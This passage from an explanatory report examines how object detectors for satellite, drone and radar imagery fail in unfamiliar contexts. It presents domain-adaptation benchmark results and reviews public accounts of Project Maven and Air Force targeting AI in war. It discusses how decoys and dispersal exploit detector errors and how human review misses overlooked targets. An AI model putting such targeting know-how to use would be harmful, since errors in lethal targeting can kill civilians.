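| 5% of labels, unlabelled images and DINOv2 | 90.1 | 73.3 | 68.6 | 77.5 |
| All DOTA labels | 94.8 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 82.3 |

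The full method cut the performance drop from 38 per cent to 6 per cent, leaving a gap of 4.8 points. Most of the improvement, 19.3 points, came from ordinary training on 5 per cent of the labels. Self-training on the unlabelled images added another 4.1 points, and the parts that use DINOv2 added the last 2.9. Replacing DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, made almost no difference, with a score of 77.6. The best competing method, which used the xView images but no DOTA labels, scored 63.3.

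Unlabelled images improved plane detection more than 1 per cent of the labels did, but for storage tanks the labels helped much more. One explanation is that xView and DOTA have different rules for which tanks to label or how to box them, which a detector can learn from a few labelled images but not from unlabelled ones. The teacher may also have detected too few tanks at the start for self-training to work well.

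The 5 per cent was a random sample of the training data, so it probably covered many kinds of place. Labels from a single airfield or port might help much less elsewhere. The validation images also come from DOTA's random split, so the results show adaptation to DOTA's usual sites and backgrounds.

Self-training could also preserve a harmful dependence on context. If the teacher gives an aircraft on a road a confidence of 0.02, the student receives no box for that aircraft and learns to treat it as background. DINOv2 cannot recover the missed aircraft, because the method checks only boxes above a minimum confidence, and the best setting for that minimum was 0.3.

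### From photographs to radar

Switching to SAR changes the image more than switching between optical sensors. The radar points sideways and measures the strength of the echoes. Smooth surfaces, such as calm water and concrete, reflect the pulse away and look dark. Metal corners send it back and look bright, so an aircraft may appear as a cluster of bright points without a clear outline. The image has no colour, and tall objects lean towards the sensor instead of away from it.

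Some context carries over from optical to radar images, though it looks different. A ship at sea still has a fairly even background, now dark and speckled, but beside a quay, cranes and containers can be as bright as the ship. A detector trained to find ships in blue or green water would have to learn the new appearance of both the ship and the sea.

Han and colleagues tested their method on this change by moving a ship detector from HRRSD, a set of optical images, to SSDD, a set of radar images. The detector was first trained on 2,165 optical images containing 3,975 ships. SSDD has 1,160 images, so 1 per cent of its training set is at most 12 images. The table gives AP for ships at an IoU of 0.5.

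| Method | 1% of radar labels | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled radar images only | 55.1 | 68.8 | 73.5 |
| With self-training on unlabelled radar images | 58.2 | 69.4 | 75.7 |
| With DINOv2 as well | 61.4 | 70.6 | 78.0 |

DINOv2 raised the scores by 1 to 3 points even though it had never been trained on radar images. Han and colleagues note that its features were poorer on radar than on photographs, but it could still separate many ships from the background.

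The results do not show how much the optical training helped on radar images. Han and colleagues give no score for the detector before it saw any radar images, or for a detector that started without the ship photographs. A dozen labelled radar images might have been nearly enough on their own, since many of the ships are bright shapes on a dark sea. They also give no score for training on all the radar labels, so the gap between that and their detector is unknown.

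Adapting a ship detector to SSDD does not ensure that it will work on other coasts, because even a network trained only on radar images may fail in a new place, as Shaya's classifiers did.

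## What is known from military reconnaissance

Two US defence bodies helped make xView. Some of the researchers worked at or for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Others worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses overhead imagery for commanders and intelligence services. Both have a use for software that searches more images than people have time to look at.

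Lam and colleagues describe the dataset in more general terms, as a way to advance research on small objects, rare classes, larger numbers of classes and fine distinctions, such as that between a sailboat and an oil tanker. The applications they list are civilian, including estimating income from vehicle density and finding damage after disasters. The military purpose therefore has to be inferred from the sponsors' work, though the inference is fairly safe. They also expected xView's variety of places to "drive a need for contextual understanding", so they seem to have regarded context mainly as helpful.

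From 2022, NGA produced computer-vision models for Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to find objects in drone and satellite imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. That does not mean Maven's fielded detectors were trained on xView or share its weaknesses.

### Why so little is public

Maven's budget is classified, and the program has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since soon after a 2018 controversy over Google's part in it. Kraus (2026) reports this in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Manson drew on hundreds of interviews, but Kraus cautions that some of her sources may have given her a curated view.

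Many of the details that emerged in 2026 come from Manson's book or from interviews with her, so five articles that agree may all rely on one source. The earlier reports come mostly from officials describing their own projects. Nobody published the test images, the number of objects or a definition of accuracy for any of the cases below. An accuracy of 60 per cent could mean that the detector found 60 per cent of the objects, that 60 per cent of its boxes were right, or that it correctly named 60 per cent of the objects it was shown.

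### Maven's first deployment

Maven began in April 2017 with video from drones. A team of analysts working around the clock could review only a fraction of the footage from one drone, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The project's detector drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings so that analysts would not have to watch every minute.

The first deployment came that December. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that the team had trained the detector on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the new location differed from the training footage and might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals missing from some training videos. A few days into the trial, the detector identified about 60 per cent of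 objects correctly. The team refined it six times in about eight days, and the figure rose to around 80 per cent. Shanahan considered refinement in the first five days essential because the surroundings were new.

This is good evidence that an unfamiliar place caused trouble, but the size of the performance drop is unknown because Government Executive gives no score for the original kind of footage. The account also doesn't separate the effects of context from those of objects. Scrub is background, but a goat is a new object that a detector can mistake for a person. Refining the detector on local video would have taught it about both.

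Kraus, however, who places the 2017 deployment in Somalia rather than the Middle East, writes that special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. This error rate and the 80 per cent figure could both be true. For example, if a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also draws 100 boxes around other things, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 56 per cent of its boxes are wrong.

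In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says early models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. A cloud's surroundings don't suggest a school bus, so that error looks more like poor shape recognition than a learned expectation about which objects appear where.

### Green ground, snow and broken tanks

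Once the models had become good enough in desert conditions, the military tried them in the Philippines. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson says accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. Of the reported cases, this one most resembles a failure caused by context, because the background was largely green. But she adds that the objects were different too, and a detector not trained on the local boats and vehicles could have failed on any background.

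The models failed again in Ukraine in 2022, when scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. They could not recognise tanks, handle objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off. The last problem has little to do with surroundings, because both tanks may stand in the same field. This failure suggests that the models lacked training examples of the objects themselves.

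To fix this, the US military collected more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks heading to Kyiv, and had companies retrain the models. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says they did some of this overnight. The models' scores recovered, though she told The Wire China that it took time. By May, according to Kraus, a US Army corps was frequently sending Ukraine the positions of possible targets, as many as 267 in one day.

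The choice of pictures could have created a new shortcut. A picture of a column gives a detector many examples of tanks, but it also trains it to associate tanks with lines of vehicles on main roads. Neither interview covers whether the retrained models were worse at detecting a single tank at the edge of a wood.

In a widely repeated comparison from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was closer to 60 per cent and fell to 30 per cent in snow. York (2024) reports these figures in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, citing Bloomberg, but does not say who supplied them or whether the soldiers and the software saw the same images. Manson says the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy. The 84 per cent figure may come from a later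 test by one unit.

Even if the figures are right, snow changes more than the background. It covers part of a tank and hides its edges, and winter light is lower. The drone detector of seals also did worse in winter scenes, where camouflage was a better explanation than a learned association with background. The soldiers' score in snow is missing. If it also fell by half, the tanks were harder to see. If it stayed near 84 per cent, the images still held enough evidence and the software failed to use it, possibly because its training data included few tanks in snow.

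### The Air Force missile test

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time.

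The 90 per cent in the title refers to the program's confidence, which Simpson described as "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The article says the program had performed well under the original conditions but gives no figure, so it does not support describing the result as a fall in accuracy from 90 per cent to 25.

At least three things changed together: the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles. The angle alone can change an object's outline, as when an airliner's tail appears to lean. The view from above would also have shown different ground around the missiles. Simpson blamed the failure on the wrong training data, and nothing in his account suggests that the ground mattered more than the other changes.

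The misplaced confidence may be more serious than the low score. An analyst normally uses confidence to decide which detections to check first, and one who trusted 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence would expect 10 errors and get 75. The usual remedy is more training data, but according to the article, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

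### Objects in unexpected places

Climate and season vary naturally, but armed forces also deliberately move equipment to places where the enemy does not expect it. A commander already knows where the other side's airfields are, so finding an aircraft dispersed to a road is more useful than finding one on its usual apron. Aircraft on roads are also rarer in training images, so detectors might be weakest on the objects that matter most.

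The share of missed detections caused by context bias should depend on where the target is hidden. An aircraft on a road can be in plain view, so a detector that misses it there but finds it on an apron may well be relying on the apron. Trees hide much of a vehicle parked in woods, so even an unbiased detector would miss some vehicles there. Context may help in that case, since tracks leading into the trees could be the best evidence of a vehicle. A ship on the open sea may be easier to find than one beside a quay because its background is plain. A small warship anchored among fishing boats is a harder case, because a detector might find it but misclassify it.

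A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times in 2026 considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives where the targets are not camouflaged. This fits the concern about hidden objects, but it is an opinion about weapons, not a measurement. Camouflage also changes both the object's appearance and its setting.

The opposite error is a false alarm in a place where the target is usually found, such as an emptied airfield. An enemy who expects this error can leave decoys on the apron while the real aircraft are elsewhere. Such errors can waste weapons and, near civilians, kill people.

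Military planners sometimes rely on place in the same way. Manson told Bateman that people expect to accept more risk of error at sea than on land. The argument is that once war has begun and civilian ships have had time to leave, everything in a given section of sea counts as hostile, even if the algorithm can't tell which ship it has found. Location then largely determines what an object is taken to be, so a fishing boat that failed to leave would be in danger even if the detector drew an accurate bounding box around it.

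### What a reviewer can catch

People review Maven's detections before a strike. If the image is clear enough, analysts can reject a rock labelled as a building or correct a wrong class, but reviewing detections does not reveal objects the detector missed. The following example uses invented numbers for 100 aircraft and assumes that the detector does much worse on roads and that the reviewer never makes a mistake.

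| | Airfields | Roads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Aircraft the detector finds | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| False alarms | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Detections left after review | 72 | 6 | 78 |

The review removes every false alarm, so the share of correct boxes rises from 66 to 100 per cent. It does not recover the 22 missed aircraft, 14 of which are on roads. As a result, only 8 per cent of the aircraft on the final list are on roads, when the true share is 20 per cent, and a commander could wrongly conclude that the enemy has dispersed hardly any.

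There is too much imagery for analysts to find the missed aircraft by searching it all themselves. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. A more practical check is to have people search a random sample of the images in which the detector found nothing, with extra samples from roads and woods. They could then estimate how many objects the detector misses, although they would not find most of them.

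Speed also weakens the review of false alarms. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps, reports that army leaders hope to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions not to strike. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell, and a cell of that size would have about 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. GZERO Media (2026) reports that large language models helped raise the number of targets the system can process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding.

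Detectors can sometimes find people whom humans miss or notice late. Manson describes a farmer walking across a field that US forces were about to strike. The algorithm noticed the farmer quickly, the humans took about 40 seconds, and the forces called off the strike. During a live raid, another algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. These examples are selected successes, with no count of the people the algorithms missed.

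### Private data, more sensors and retraining

Defenders of fielded systems can argue that tests on xView and DOTA are a poor guide to how those systems perform. The armed forces have their own images, combine several sensors and retrain their models often, whereas most academic tests train a detector once on public photographs. This argument has some merit. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which developers improve the software, soldiers try it in an exercise and the developers respond. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved its performance across different conditions.

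That worked because the soldiers noticed the problem. They are likely to notice a rise in false alarms, but missed objects are not marked on the screen. Like self-training, routine corrections will produce few labels for aircraft on roads, because the labels come from the model's own detections, even though analysts have checked them. A 90-day cycle is also slow when an air force can disperse in a day, although the overnight work on Ukraine shows that teams can move faster in an emergency. Manson stresses that models suited to the local terrain and the enemy's weapons matter most in the opening days of a war.

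Adding sensors helps most when their errors are independent. US Central Command's version of the Maven system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and such systems can combine video with radar and intercepted signals. A radio transmission from a stretch of road is evidence of an aircraft regardless of how the photograph looks. But that evidence is missing if the crew keeps radio silence, and a radar detector can learn its own background shortcuts, as Shaya's vehicle classifiers did.

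Private data is hard for outsiders to judge, and the reported history is mixed. When Maven began, the military had years of old video that the team could not use. Service members who volunteered to label images did so inconsistently, and some wrote expletives on them. NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, but Manson says problems with labels persist.

A large image collection does not guarantee a good detector. In 2023 the US military began a major effort to gather images of Chinese vessels. By the summer of 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy is still well short of what anyone would want. Some of the reasons are unrelated to context. A drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with one camera, and late deliveries and trouble fitting the algorithms to different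 aircraft hampered attempts to put them on drones.

### Use and testing in 2025 and 2026

Maven's use has grown quickly. CSIS reports that the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. The system had over 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, which builds the software, claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS used that rate to estimate about 80,000 users by May 2026. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes plans for an eight-hour operator course and quotes a training official who says the system is spreading so fast that training must come as quickly as possible.

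None of this measures accuracy, since a thousand strikes in a day could include many mistakes or few, and the count leaves out targets the detectors overlooked. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. The Modern War Institute (2026), at the US Military Academy, is more cautious and says that algorithms can search on a larger scale than people can, though not necessarily more accurately. Mistakes may also become harder to discover afterwards. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that the Pentagon cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

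A general claim about "AI" in the war may refer to large language models. Manson explains that these models speed up the steps after detection, such as comparing courses of action, but do not find targets in images. Improvements in them therefore do not show that the image detectors have become better at finding targets in snow or forests.

The most detailed public account of military testing is Probasco's description of Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Soldiers, developers and testers start with simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets. The corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Its commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, which is a sensible goal for the whole system but does not measure the detector separately. If the practice targets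 stand in the open, an exercise can go well even if the detector would miss every vehicle under trees.

Much less is known about how NGA tests the detection models themselves. CSIS says that NGA produced the models but does not describe how NGA tests them, so it is unknown whether NGA holds out whole regions and seasons or scores objects in unusual places separately. Manson told Bateman that the Pentagon requires testing as part of its push for faster adoption, but that the public still needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is and is not reliable.
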